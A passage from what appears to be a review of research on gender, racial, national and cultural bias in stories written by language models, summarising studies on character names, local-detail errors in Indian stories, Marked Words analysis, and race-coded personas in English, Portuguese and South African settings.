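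- Llama 3.1 8B linked boys with action and initiative, most strongly in Japanese and Spanish. Its pattern in English had little in common with its pattern in several other languages, whereas Qwen's patterns were similar in most languages.

The results on nationality are much more limited. The main example in the text is that the smallest model linked Chinese families with industriousness. Religion and class had clearer effects. Llama 3.1 8B used words such as "obedient" and "diligent" more often for Muslim families, and more affectionate and playful words for Christian ones. Qwen's stories featured markets and hard work for working-class families, and creativity and gardens for wealthy ones.

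Ouyang and colleagues do not compare whether language or nationality has the larger effect, although their design would allow it. The nationality belongs to the parent who makes the request, so a story about a talking rabbit would be a good answer for any of the 27 nationalities. Since every nationality appears with every religion, many prompts describe unusual families, such as Buddhists from Saudi Arabia. This helps separate the effects of nationality and religion but makes the prompts less typical of real requests.

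The Swahili results are especially doubtful, because only 49% of the stories requested in Swahili, and 31% of those from Llama 3.1 8B, passed an automatic check that they were in that language. Any comparison with Swahili therefore uses only the stories that passed.

*Once Upon a Bias* (Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues, 2026) confirms the gender differences in English, using 62,873 bedtime stories from a larger set of 16 models. Words about acting and achieving were 8.5% more common in stories for sons than in stories for daughters, and words about warmth and relationships were 6.7% less common. The prompts mention 35 countries, but the study compares sons and daughters within each country, so these figures don't measure how the country changes a story.

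### How accurate are the local details?

Counting national symbols doesn't show whether they are right. To find out, Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *TALES*, asked people from across India to read stories set in places they knew. They first showed GPT-4 stories to 24 people in focus groups and individual sessions, and sorted the complaints into seven types:

| Type of misrepresentation | Example |
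|---|---|
| Cultural inaccuracy | A wedding guest wears a *mundavalya*, an ornament only for the bride and groom |
| Unlikely scenario | The whole city of Pune is decorated for one wedding |
| Cliché | Filter coffee is a staple of every South Indian household |
| Oversimplification | A family eats "Kolkata fish curry" instead of a particular dish |
| Factual error | A boy rides a camel into a desert at the edge of Jodhpur, where there is none |
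| Linguistic inaccuracy | A character calls her aunt *Phuphaji*, a word for an uncle |
| Logical error | The priest at a local temple is called Father Thomas |

One participant concluded, "I would say the writer is not from India." Rettberg and Wigers similarly felt that gpt-4o-mini saw most countries from outside.

In the main study, 108 people from 71 cities, towns and villages read five stories each, in English or one of 13 Indian languages. They marked 2,925 problems in 540 stories, an average of 5.4 per story, and 88% of the stories had at least one.

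Stories in Hindi, Bengali, Nepali and Tamil, which have a moderate amount of text available for training, had 56% more problems than stories in English. Stories in the nine languages with less text, such as Marathi, Odia and Urdu, had about four times as many as those in English. Most of the increase came from faulty language. Cultural inaccuracies fell from 0.8 per story in English to 0.7 in the first group and 0.4 in the second.

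Bhagat and colleagues attribute this fall to fewer cultural references in the stories. The median number of references was 11 lower in the second group than in English, but stories contained about 69 on average, so this probably explains only part of the fall. Readers faced with many language mistakes may also have marked fewer problems of other kinds.

The size of the place mattered less. Stories set in places with under 100,000 people had a median of one more problem than stories set in cities of over a million.

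The models also differed in how much local detail they attempted:

| Model | Problems per story | Cultural references per story | References with an error | Relatability (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.9 | 87 | 4.5% | 4.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.8 | 76 | 8.3% | 3.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5.2 | 74 | 7.1% | 3.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.5 | 46 | 8.6% | 3.3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 6.5 | 62 | 10.9% | 2.8 |
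| Aya 32B | 7.8 | 70 | 11.4% | 2.7 |

Llama had the fewest problems per story partly because it included the fewest references. A model can avoid problems by writing a story that could happen anywhere, so auditors need to count the references as well as the problems. Gemini did well on both measures.

Only one person read each story, and readers were told to mark anything that seemed awkward or clichéd as well as errors. The study had no stories by human writers for comparison, so it is unclear how many of the same complaints readers would make about a novelist from another part of India.

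The study cannot test for a common plot, because its prompts supplied much of the plot. One prompt was for a story about a character who returns home after many years to celebrate a local festival, and another was for a story about a teenager who has lost touch with their cultural roots. These plots are close to those of the stories that gpt-4o-mini wrote without such instructions.

Bhagat and colleagues then turned the readers' complaints into 1,683 factual questions to test whether the models lacked the knowledge. On average, the six models answered 77% correctly in English and 60% in the Indian languages. Each model did about as well on questions about its own mistakes, with averages of 76% and 60%. Models can often answer correctly about a custom they have misrepresented in a story, and there are other local facts that they know but don't use.

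These scores overstate the models' knowledge somewhat, since 43% of the English questions and 28% of the others were multiple choice or true/false, which a model can get right by guessing. Some questions also asked which of two sentences contained a cliché. A model can recognise a cliché when asked and still use it in a story, so those questions are weak evidence of whether it lacks local knowledge.

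## Who appears in generated stories when the prompt does not mention race?

In the largest study of this question, most characters had names typical of White Americans, and names typical of other groups went mainly to characters who needed help. The study tested models from 2023, which are now obsolete, and the evidence on newer models is mixed. When OpenAI's GPT-4o had to state a race for the people it invented, it made 99% of them White. But Claude models from 2025 often named their fictional experts Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen. Researchers also disagree about what share of characters each group should have.

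### Half a million stories about Americans

For *Laissez-Faire Harms* (2024), Shieh, Vassel and colleagues collected 500,000 short texts from ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and PaLM 2 between August and November 2023. Their prompts covered 50 everyday situations: 15 at school, 15 at work and 20 between partners, friends or siblings. Each prompt asked for a story of up to 100 words about an "American" character and did not mention race.

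Every situation had two versions. In one, nobody had power over anyone else, as when a single student does well in a subject. In the other, a stronger character helped or outranked a weaker one, as when a star student mentors a struggling one or a doctor treats a patient. Each model answered each of the 100 prompts 1,000 times.

### How a first name becomes a probability

About 91% of the responses identified people by first name only. Few first names belong to a single group, so Shieh and colleagues gave each name a probability for each group:

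P(group | name) = people in the group with that name / all people with that name

Their main source was Florida's voter register, in which 27 million people report their own race. In it, 88% of people named John are White and 72% of people named Maria are Latino. The register has no separate category for Pacific Islanders or for people of Middle Eastern or North African origin, so the researchers used the names of people on Wikipedia to estimate how likely a name is to belong to each of these groups. They calculated each group's share of characters by averaging the probability for that group over all the characters.

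The representation ratio compares that share with the population:

Representation ratio = group's share of characters / group's share of the population

Suppose a model writes about eight Johns and two Marias, and 90% of real Johns and 20% of real Marias are White. The expected number of White characters is 8 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.2 = 7.6 of the 10, or 76%. If White people make up 60% of the population, the ratio is 76% / 60%, or about 1.27. A ratio of 1 would mean the stories match the population.

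In the stories without a power difference, between 71% and 84% of characters were White, depending on the model and setting, and no other group exceeded 13%. The median ratio for White characters was between 1.25 and 1.34. For the other groups, it ranged from 0.22 (Middle Eastern and North African characters at work) to 0.66.

The choice of voter register explains a small part of the overrepresentation of White people. They make up 63.9% of Florida's registered voters but 59.3% of the US population, so a model that drew names at random from the register would already score 1.08.

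### Groups that barely appear

The stories contained almost no names with more than a 10% probability of being Native American or 24% of being Pacific Islander. First names are a poor guide to these groups, since a Native American character called John would count as mostly White. So Shieh and colleagues also searched the texts for terms such as "Native American" and "Samoa" and for the names of Native nations. Such terms were rare and most of the nations never appeared, which is better evidence of omission than the first names are.

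The representation ratio can hide this kind of omission. Pacific Islanders had the highest ratio of any minority in the stories about work, 0.66, probably because many common names each add a tiny probability that the character is a Pacific Islander.

### Star students and struggling students

Minority characters became much more common once the prompt included a weaker character. To measure this, the study uses the subordination ratio:

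Subordination ratio = group's share of weaker characters / group's share of stronger characters

Suppose that in 100 stories, 20 of the struggling students and 4 of the star students have Latino names. The ratio for Latino students is 20% divided by 4%, or 5. A ratio above 1 means the group appears more often in the weaker role.

The table shows how often some names occurred in the school stories of all five models together. Each column covers 75,000 stories.

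| Name | Most likely group | Student with no power difference | Star student | Struggling student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarah | White (75%) | 11,699 | 10,925 | 5,939 |
| John | White (88%) | 5,915 | 5,239 | 3,005 |
| Maria | Latino (72%) | 550 | 364 | 13,580 |
| Juan | Latino (87%) | 8 | 12 | 2,213 |
| Jamal | Black (73%) | 9 | 40 | 211 |
| Amari | Black (86%) | 176 | 1,251 | 2 |
| Priya | Asian (68%) | 0 | 52 | 21 |
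| Ahmed | Middle Eastern or North African (71%) | 0 | 0 | 134 |

Maria was the struggling student in 18% of the stories and the star student in only 0.5%. Amari and Priya are exceptions to this pattern, but they were star students only in PaLM 2's stories. In the stories about work, Priya was the weaker character 490 times and never the stronger one.

Gender also mattered. White girls were typically four times as common among star students as among struggling ones, and White men were the dominant group in the work stories.

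Shieh and colleagues then focused on names strongly linked to one group. They calculated the ratio for names above each probability threshold from 1% to 100%, then took the median. Asian, Black, Latino and Middle Eastern or North African characters had the weaker role in 104 of 120 combinations of model, setting, group and gender, compared with one of 30 for White characters.

The highest of these medians was about 1,309, for male Latino students in Claude 2.0's stories. Ratios this large depend more on how rarely a group appears in the stronger role than on how often it appears in the weaker one. In a conference abstract from October 2025, Shieh and colleagues report that Claude named the struggling student Juan 1,380 times and the star student Juan once. If ten star students had been called Juan instead of one, the ratio would have fallen from 1,380 to 138, although readers would hardly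 have noticed the difference. The share of Claude's struggling students who were called Juan, 9%, is more informative.

The wording of the prompts may have exaggerated the pattern. In the paper's printed examples, "American" describes only the stronger character, as in "an American star student who mentors a struggling student". A model could take this as a hint that the other student comes from abroad, and many of the stories fit that reading. In one by Claude, John teaches Spanish to Maria, who has just moved from Mexico and is a native speaker. In one by ChatGPT 4, Charlie helps Ahmed from Cairo with both engineering and English. Repeating the test with both students described as American would show how much of the effect remains. The hint cannot explain why Jamal, a common name among Black Americans, was also more often the struggling student, or why White characters were so common in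 stories with no weaker character.

### What newer models assume

No one seems to have published a repeat of this study on current models. Later studies approach the question in other ways, mostly using models that newer versions have also replaced.

Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026), in *The Personality Trap*, asked five models to invent people from their answers to a personality test. The test has 24 yes-or-no questions, none of which reveals race. For each of 826 completed tests, themselves simulated by GPT-4o, the models had to describe a matching person, including their race, job and location. The researchers repeated this ten times:

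| Race | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| White | 99.0% | 88.6% |
| Asian | 0.6% | 3.1% |
| Latino | 0.1% | 7.3% |
| Black | 0.05% | 1.0% |

About four of the 8,260 people in GPT-4o's stories were Black. The other three models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two versions of Llama, also favoured White people.

These figures don't show that GPT-4o treats nearly everyone as White, because each request was separate and the model could not balance one person against the next. If it chose the most likely race every time, a group that makes up 60% of a population would get 100% of the answers. Either way, the invented people are useless as substitutes for survey respondents.

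The assumed race also depended on personality. When Amidei and colleagues changed the answers to give the highest score for psychoticism, a trait linked with aggression and disregard for convention, the White share in GPT-4o's output fell to 90%. People whose race the study classed as "other" made up most of the difference.

Tan and Lee (2025), in *Unmasking Implicit Bias*, looked for a default without asking models to state a race. They had GPT-4o generate 100 scenes between two characters called Alex and Blake, such as an employee asking a supervisor to approve a presentation, and five small models wrote Blake's reply. They then repeated each scene with identity terms for both characters. As in Rathore's comparison of Indian stories, a program turned each text into a list of numbers, and the distance between two replies *a* and *b* was

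Distance = 1 − (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

which is 0 if the lists point in the same direction. The identity with the smallest distance from the original reply is the one that the model seems to assume already. This resembles the way Urman and colleagues found the least marked country in image prompts.

Calling Blake "Caucasian" changed the reply least in three of the five models. This is weak evidence, because if each model had picked one of the test's five racial groups at random, three or more would have picked "Caucasian" about 6% of the time. The results were clearer for disability and nationality. Calling Blake non-disabled changed the reply least in all five models, and calling Blake native-born changed it least in four.

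A default in dialogue may not apply to stories. In Tan and Lee's dialogues, four models were closest to a middle-aged Blake, but *Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change* (2026) found that when the prompt didn't give an age, most stories had younger protagonists and few had middle-aged ones.

Some writers have noticed a White default in their own work. *Fabula* (Mirowski, Wedin and colleagues, 2026) describes a story-planning tool from Google DeepMind that 25 writers tested in individual sessions. One had deliberately given no hints about the characters and found that "people were white and middle class". Another used gender-neutral terms and kept getting "a 40 something white male". A third reported that the tool's first choice was always White. At the time, the tool used Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Google DeepMind had replaced with newer models by February 2026. The tool also plans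 each character in detail before writing any scenes, so it may specify traits that a short story would leave open. The paper does not report how often this happened, so the remarks show that the default exists but not how strong it is.

### Elias, Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen

Newer models rarely seem to call their heroes Sarah or John. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (Hamilton and Mimno, 2026) covers 20,000 stories that Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4 Mini and a small version of OLMo wrote in response to five versions of the request "Write a story". The name Elias appeared in 26.5% of the stories, Mara in 16.7% and Elara in 13.1%. About half of the stories included a lighthouse, and common characters included clockmakers, bakers and librarians in what looks like a pre-industrial village.

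These characters are hard to assign to any American racial group. Elara is nearly absent from the 2,700 recent English-language novels that Hamilton and Mimno used for comparison. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, which covered 20 models including GPT-5.4 Nano and DeepSeek V4 Flash, found that only 52% of named characters in English stories had a first name on the US government's list of names given to real people. Nearly a third of all characters in the study had no name, only a role such as "the detective". The method that Shieh and colleagues used would therefore be of little use for many of today's stories.

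Requests for a modern expert produce different names. Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen, the invented people who turn up across the web in AI-generated documents, come mainly from Claude models. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *The Ghost Couple*, traced them by asking 20 models for fictional experts, with 30 prompts each for one expert, a pair and a trio. The table shows how often the Claude names appeared in four of the nine Claude versions:

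| Model | Elena Vasquez, one expert | Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen, pair |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 66% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 10% | 3% |

Claude Opus 4 often added a third expert, Amara Okafor, and the three names appeared together in up to 20% of its trios. Gemini 2.5 Flash named its single expert Aris Thorne in 93% of answers. The GPT models favoured Elara Voss, though much less strongly.

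Claude's three experts have a Spanish, a Chinese and a Nigerian surname, and all of them hold positions of authority, whereas in Claude 2.0's stories Juan was almost always the student who needed help. The prompts are too different for a direct comparison, but the names and the high share of Latin American characters in the English stories of *StereoTales* suggest that the White default of 2023 does not hold for every kind of request. Brzozowski and Chung interpret the later decline of the Vasquez and Chen names as deliberate suppression by Anthropic, but the rates alone can't show whether it was intended. The 10% for Opus 4.7 is only three answers out of 30.

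More minority names do not necessarily mean fewer stereotypes. In *AI Names*, Voss asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to name a character in a novel, 100 times for each role. The software developer was Marcus Chen every time. None of the plumbers was called Chen, and about 80 of them had Italian, Polish or Irish surnames, with Mario Castellano the most common name. For "the protagonist", 11 of the 100 names had a Spanish surname and 19 had the surname Chen, which is about three times the Asian American share of the US population (about 6%). Voss asked only for names, and requests for whole stories may produce different results.

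### What share should each group have?

Shieh and colleagues compare their characters with the US census. In *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations*, Dimgba, Oba and colleagues (2025) reject population shares as a target and aim for an equal share for each group. They argue that equal shares offset historical bias and guarantee that small groups are visible.

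Researchers asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4 Turbo for batches of 24 stories about people in a given field of work. The prompt said that each character should have an ethnicity, without naming one. The target was 25% for each of four groups. Asian and Pacific Islander characters exceeded that share in all three models, while African and Latino characters fell below it.

That differs from the Shieh study, where the characters were mostly White, and the prompt probably explains much of the difference. A model that has to write 24 different stories in one answer can vary the characters from one story to the next, and the word "ethnicity" is a cue to do so.

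A preliminary test of OpenAI's o4-mini shows how much a group's measured representation depends on the baseline. The table compares one batch of 24 stories about architects and engineers with the US population figures that Dimgba and colleagues cite. The last two columns divide each group's share in the stories by its share of the population and by 25%, respectively.

| Descent | Share of stories | Share of US population | Ratio to population | Ratio to equal shares |
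|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 42% | 6.6% | 6.4 | 1.7 |
| European | 25% | 58.9% | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| African | 17% | 13.6% | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 13% | 19.1% | 0.7 | 0.5 |

White characters match an equal split between groups, but their share is less than half of the White share of the US population. Black characters are slightly overrepresented compared with the US population and underrepresented compared with an equal split. Only the Latino shortage and the Asian excess appear on both measures. The Asian excess over population share depends on the country used for comparison. More than half of the world's people live in Asia, so Asian characters are underrepresented by global shares. The study also counts Middle Eastern people as Asian, while the US figures do not. The sample is so small that one story changes a group's share by four percentage points.

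Equal shares depend on how many groups a researcher defines. Each group should have 25% if there are four, but about 14% under the seven categories that Shieh and colleagues use, including Pacific Islanders, who make up 0.3% of Americans. The four-group scheme has no target for Native Americans. Population shares avoid this problem, but they require a country, which an open prompt may not give, and they make the smallest groups so rare that a user who requested 100 stories would probably never see a Pacific Islander.

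Generated stories can also be compared with published fiction. Hamilton and Mimno do this for names and find that the name Elias is about 900 times as common in the generated stories as in the novels. Comparing race in the same way would show whether models add to human authors' bias or merely repeat it. It would not show what is fair, because novels may leave out the same groups. It would also be difficult, because novelists also often don't state a character's race.

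For some uses, the purpose of the text determines who should appear in it. Invented survey respondents should match the population they represent. Fictional patients in medical training should match the people who get the disease. *Generation of Case-Based Materials Using Large Language Models in Health Professions Education*, a review of such cases, reports that these patients often do not match and that the cases over-represent stereotyped groups.

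The method of counting can change the result even when the comparison population is agreed. *Dreaming Up Authors* (2026) compared the surnames of researchers that models invented with those of real authors. When it weighted the real surnames by the number of papers they appear on, the two groups had a similar ethnic mix. But it also reports that English and other Western names were 1.5 to 1.6 times too common among the invented researchers, apparently based on a count that gave each surname equal weight.

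The subordination ratio avoids most of this dispute because it compares two roles within the same stories. Maria is the struggling student 37 times as often as the star, and nothing in a prompt that doesn't mention race justifies that gap, whatever share of students ought to be Latino.

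## How does naming or implying a character's race change the story?

Naming a character's race often changes the theme of a story as well as the character's looks. In stories by models from 2023 and 2024, Black women drew strength from their ancestors and fought racism on behalf of a community, while white women left dull jobs and discovered themselves. Implying race through a surname seems to have a weaker effect than stating it, partly because models don't always associate the surname with the group. GPT-4o often set its English stories about Black women in Africa, and the word "Black" doesn't reliably place an English story in the United States or a Portuguese one in Brazil. Most of this evidence comes from small studies or models that newer versions have replaced.

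### The Marked Words method

*Marked Personas* (Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky, 2023) looked for stereotypes by counting words from fixed lists of traits that Americans associate with Black and white people. GPT-4's descriptions of Black people contained more of these words than descriptions written by volunteers, but the words were all positive, such as "tall" and "athletic". GPT-3.5's descriptions of white people contained more of the traits associated with Black people than its descriptions of Black people did. The lists also missed recurring images, such as hair as a crown passed down by earlier generations.

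Their alternative, Marked Words, needs no list. It compares texts about one group with texts about an unmarked group and keeps the words that are distinctly more common in the first set. A simple ratio such as lift would give too much weight to rare words, so the method uses a test that political scientists published in 2008. Suppose a word occurs *y*₁ times among the *n*₁ words about the group and *y*₂ times among the *n*₂ words about the unmarked group. In the study's other texts, it occurs *a* times among *N* words. Then

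δ = ln[(*y*₁ + *a*) / (*n*₁ + *N* − *y*₁ − *a*)] − ln[(*y*₂ + *a*) / (*n*₂ + *N* − *y*₂ − *a*)]

*z* = δ / √(1/(*y*₁ + *a*) + 1/(*y*₂ + *a*))

and the word counts as distinctive if *z* is above 1.96.

Suppose each of the two sets has 10,000 words and the other texts have 20,000. If "strength" occurs 30 times in the first set, 5 times in the second and 10 times elsewhere, *z* is 3.2 and the word passes. A word that occurs three times in the first set, never in the second and once elsewhere has a *z* of only 1.2, even though its raw ratio is infinite.

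For Black women, a word has to pass the test twice, once against texts about white people and once against texts about men.

Researchers have to choose the unmarked groups in advance. Cheng and colleagues chose white people and men, which suits American English but wouldn't suit Hindi stories, where most characters are South Asian. Someone also has to judge whether a distinctive word reflects a stereotype.

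### Distinctive words in descriptions and stories

Cheng and colleagues first collected 2,700 descriptions of people from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, covering five racial or ethnic groups and three genders. The words "heritage", "culture" and "proud" were distinctive in descriptions of several non-white groups, as were "strength" and "resilience" in descriptions of Black women. The distinctive words for white people mostly described their hair, eyes and skin.

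They then generated 450 stories, 30 for each combination of race and gender, with prompts such as "Write a story about a Black woman". According to the paper, words about striving, such as "determined", "dreams" and "worked hard", defined the stories about marked groups, especially women of colour. In one example, Delilah Washington puts up with her colleagues' prejudice and wins a promotion that usually goes to white men. In another, a white man called Jack saves up and travels the world.

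The published word lists only partly support this claim. "Worked", "hard" and "determined" were distinctive of Latin American characters, and "dreams" was distinctive of women in general. The distinctive words for Black characters were nearly all names, such as Tyler and Nathaniel, and included neither "strength" nor "resilience". With so few stories, a word had to be very frequent to count as distinctive, so the theme may still have been present. But the evidence for it is much stronger in the descriptions.

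The race labels also led to mentions of places that weren't in the prompts. The distinctive words included "Beijing" and "Shanghai" for Asian characters, "Mexico" for Latin American ones, and "village" and "desert" for Middle Eastern ones. For the unmarked groups, the only distinctive words other than names and labels were neutral ones such as "town" and "shop".

None of the most distinctive words in the descriptions was negative. Cheng and colleagues argue that praise can still do harm, citing research that links the ideal of the "Strong Black Woman" with psychological distress and poor health. That research concerns women who live with the expectation and doesn't show whether generated stories add to it.

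### Labels compared with surnames

In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) repeated the Marked Words test on five open-weight models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families. They asked the models to write self-descriptions and social media profiles as a given person, so their results don't cover stories.

Some prompts used a label, such as "a Hispanic woman". Others gave the same information as on a form ("a person of gender 'female'") or used only a title and surname, such as "Ms. Garcia". With all the prompts combined, the most distinctive words resembled those from 2023:

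| Person described | Some of the most distinctive words |
|---|---|
| Black woman | sister, strength, resilience, ancestors |
| Black man | brother, resilience, community, justice |
| Asian man | respect, heritage, martial, traditional |
| Hispanic woman | vibrant, proud, heritage, warm |
| Middle Eastern man | hospitality, faith, ancient, Muslim |
| White woman | blonde, yoga, approachable |
| White man | outdoor, straightforward, computer, beer |

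In all five models, surnames produced fewer distinctive words than labels did. Surnames also made words such as "resilience" less common in descriptions of Black people. Presenting the person's identity through interview answers had a similar effect.

A label could also change the language of the answer, as nationality words sometimes do. Gemma wrote 69.5% of its self-descriptions in a language other than English when an English prompt told it to think of a Hispanic person, but wrote all of them in English when the prompt used a Hispanic surname instead.

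Implying race with a surname may seem to reduce stereotyping more than it does, because a model doesn't always recognise the group that the surname is supposed to imply. The researchers took surnames from the US census, and Jeanbaptiste, which is typical of Black Americans, produced a history enthusiast from Paris. If the model doesn't take the character to be a Black American, the absence of "resilience" doesn't show how it would portray one.

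The number of prompts could also have made a difference. Lutz and colleagues collected 100 answers to each prompt with a label, but ten answers for each of ten surnames. Using several surnames may have made the answers more varied, whatever race the names implied.

### Race-coded companions

Companion chatbots can keep a racial identity throughout a conversation. In 2023 Meta launched AI profiles on Instagram and Facebook, including Liv, a "proud Black queer momma of two" who talked about Juneteenth, Kwanzaa and her mother's fried chicken. Critics called Liv a caricature, and Meta shut down the profiles after they attracted wide attention in 2025.

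*Stereotypically Yours* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested three small models: GPT-5-nano, Ministral 3 14B and Qwen3.5 9B. Each model answered questionnaires on aggression (scored from 29 to 145) and submissiveness (scored from 16 to 80) as 300 invented people of different races, genders, incomes and ages. The table shows how many points higher or lower men of each race scored than otherwise identical white men. Asterisks mark statistically significant differences.

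| Race | Aggression, GPT-5-nano | Aggression, Ministral | Aggression, Qwen | Submissiveness, GPT-5-nano | Submissiveness, Ministral | Submissiveness, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | −10.3* | +9.2* | +1.5 | +5.9* | +11.8* | +5.0* |
| Black | +1.1 | +21.3* | +7.7* | −0.8 | +3.4* | −0.2 |
| Hispanic | −0.2 | +24.6* | +9.5* | +0.8 | +7.9* | +3.5* |
| Indigenous | +3.0 | +32.5* | +10.3* | +0.2 | +7.2* | +3.3* |

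All three models made Asian men more submissive than white men, which matches an old American stereotype. GPT-5-nano also made Asian men less aggressive than white men. It showed no significant difference between white men and Black, Hispanic or Indigenous men, but it made low-income people 13 points more aggressive than middle-income people. Wang and colleagues suggest that its developers may have worked specifically on race.

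The models' aggression scores differed most for white people. Averaged over gender, income and age, Ministral gave them a score of 76, compared with 94 for Qwen and 97 for GPT-5-nano. The three scores for Indigenous people were all between 103 and 108. Ministral's large racial gaps therefore come mainly from the unusually low aggression of its white persona.

Ministral also rated every other group as both more aggressive and more submissive than white people, even though the two traits are near opposites. This may be because it agreed with more of the statements overall when it answered as those people. The questionnaires can't show how a companion would behave in conversation.

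The researchers also interviewed 12 American users of AI companions. Some wanted a companion who shared their culture, and some wanted an outside perspective. They disagreed about which portrayals were stereotypes. Some disliked open references to race but still expected culturally distinctive answers.

### Twelve South African names

Some names affect how models judge people. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026), 18 of 19 models rated people with names associated with Black people as less self-disciplined, and the difference was statistically significant for seven models. Eighteen models also rated people with Hispanic names as more likely to be poor, but the difference was significant for only one. The study did not ask models to write fiction.

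In *Insidious by Design*, McKenna and Tshuma (2026) asked ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Copilot to complete two story openings, varying the character's name. The character gets out of bed in one opening and collects a matric certificate, South Africa's school-leaving qualification, in the other. They used 12 names with each opening, including Mthokozisi Sithole (a Zulu man), Schalk (an Afrikaner man) and Trevino Naidoo (a South African Indian man). They collected the 96 resulting stories between September 2025 and February 2026, mostly from the free versions of the chatbots. The paper doesn't specify the underlying models.

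Characters with Black African names usually lived in townships, the segregated districts of the apartheid era, or on the edge of a city. They had little money, their families had made sacrifices for them, and they hoped for something better. The fathers of the Black men were often dead or missing. Afrikaner characters already had their next steps arranged. Grok gave Schalk a full bursary to study mechanical engineering at Stellenbosch, and ChatGPT gave him a timetable for the coming months that included joining the engineering society.

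The chatbots treated names without a clear racial signal more like white ones. Three of them, for example, gave Jo-Anne Mitchell a warm and secure home. Sioux McKenna, a character named after one of the researchers, woke up in a New York apartment overlooking Central Park. When the real McKenna repeated the prompt from her own ChatGPT account, the character became an academic in the South African town of Makhanda. The New York story is only one example, but it fits the broader tendency to use American settings when nothing suggests another country.

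Close reading can reveal differences that counting words such as "goal" or "future" might miss. Mthokozisi and Schalk both have ambitions, but Mthokozisi keeps his in a notebook and whispers encouragement to himself, while Schalk turns his into a schedule.

A study this small can't show how common such differences are. Each chatbot wrote only one story for each name and opening, and a second attempt might have turned out differently. The paper doesn't report how many stories fit each pattern, and the researchers knew the names as they read. McKenna and Tshuma call the findings suggestive rather than definitive.

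The design also mixes race with gender, because all three Afrikaner names are male. The paper reports separately that men's stories were about plans and women's were about feelings and relationships. When it contrasts Schalk with Nompilo Tshuma, a Black woman, either race or gender could explain the difference in their stories.

Some of the contrasts also seem to come from the stories' different openings. Mthokozisi is straightening his sheets, while Schalk is planning a family celebration and calls to thank his teachers, which fits the certificate story. Someone who has just finished school has more reason to plan the next year than someone who has just woken up. It would be fairer to compare Schalk's story with Mthokozisi's certificate story.

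### Black and white women in Portuguese stories

A Brazilian team studied race labels in fiction more directly in *Yet another algorithmic bias* (Bonil, Hashiguti and colleagues, 2025). In 2024 they collected 82 stories, 48 in Portuguese and 34 in English, from several versions of GPT-4, Llama 3 and Sabiá, a model trained further on Portuguese text. The prompt was "Write a short story about a Black woman" or the same sentence with "white" in place of "Black".

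Almost all the stories about Black women mention ancestry. The heroine typically inherits her strength from a grandmother or from enslaved ancestors, stands up to racism and becomes a role model for her community. White heroines more often leave an exhausting city job and find themselves through art, travel or a small town by the sea. Their stories also include grandmothers, but the connection is private and has little to do with history.

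Bonil, Gondim and colleagues (2025) followed this up in *Clustering Discourses* with 2,100 Portuguese stories from Llama 3.2 3B, a small model. Half the stories used given names from 105 countries, and each name appeared in stories about a Black woman and in stories about a white woman. This prevented the model from choosing different names for the two groups, which could have changed the plot.

A program grouped stories with similar meanings together and found three clusters:

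- Realistic stories about overcoming poverty or discrimination, mostly with Black heroines. Aisha, for example, becomes a respected figure in her community.
- Legends about queens, healers and priestesses, all of them Black. In one, a sorceress called the Black Queen defends her city with storms.
- Stories of self-discovery, 98% of them about white women. Sophia has a stable career but feels restless, and eventually finds a purpose in sharing her art.

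The researchers read only six stories from each cluster, and the paper doesn't report how many of the 2,100 stories fell outside all three. A second program was 95% accurate, on average, at identifying whether a story was about a Black or a white woman. But it may simply have detected the words *negra* (Black) and *branca* (white), since the paper doesn't mention removing them from the stories.

### Does "Black" suggest a particular country?

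The 82 stories, which varied the race term and the prompt language together, don't follow a rule that "Black" suggests the United States in English and Brazil in Portuguese.

The setting of stories about Black women depended on the model at least as much as on the language. GPT-4o often set its English stories in Africa, particularly in Nigeria or on the coast, and gave the characters African names. In one, Amina leaves a fishing village to work as a tailor in Lagos. Its Portuguese stories were less explicit about place. Sabiá drew on Brazilian life in both languages, and one of its English stories is about Yara, who practises capoeira in Salvador. Llama's stories had much the same structure in either language.

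This evidence is thin because Bonil and colleagues don't count the settings, and the GPT models wrote only 38 of the stories. If those were split evenly by language and race, about ten were English stories about Black women. The English and Portuguese terms may not match exactly either, since Portuguese speakers also use *preta* and *afrodescendente*, and the study tested only *negra*.

A Portuguese story that names no place may also be Brazilian by default, since a model that assumes a Brazilian setting may not state it. In *StereoTales*, about 80% of the characters in Portuguese stories came from Latin America.

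*Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026) looked inside a model for neurons, small units in its network, that respond to mentions of race. One neuron linked to Black identity made the model more likely to produce words such as "Mississippi", "Harlem", "Jamaica", "Haiti" and "Nigeria". The same association could therefore lead to a story set in the United States, the Caribbean or Africa.

A story can keep its plot when the place is removed. When Bonil and colleagues asked GPT-4o to find and remove bias in Amina's story, it suggested that mentioning the Atlantic might exclude readers who don't know that coast. A revised version replaced "Lagos" with "the city", but Amina still left her village, worked long hours as a tailor and wanted to inspire the younger girls at home.

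Devinney, Björklund and Björklund (2024) generated narratives in Swedish and English and found that models often treated dominant identities as the default. Running the prompts about Black women again in Swedish, French and Portuguese, with enough stories to compare how often each setting appears, would show whether the African settings are specific to English.

### Are the stories about hardship realistic?

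Some of these stories describe real conditions. Townships are still mostly Black, and a model whose Black heroines never encountered racism would also misrepresent the world. Bonil and colleagues accept that both kinds of story may match the lives of real women. They object that models so regularly assign one kind to Black women and the other to white women.

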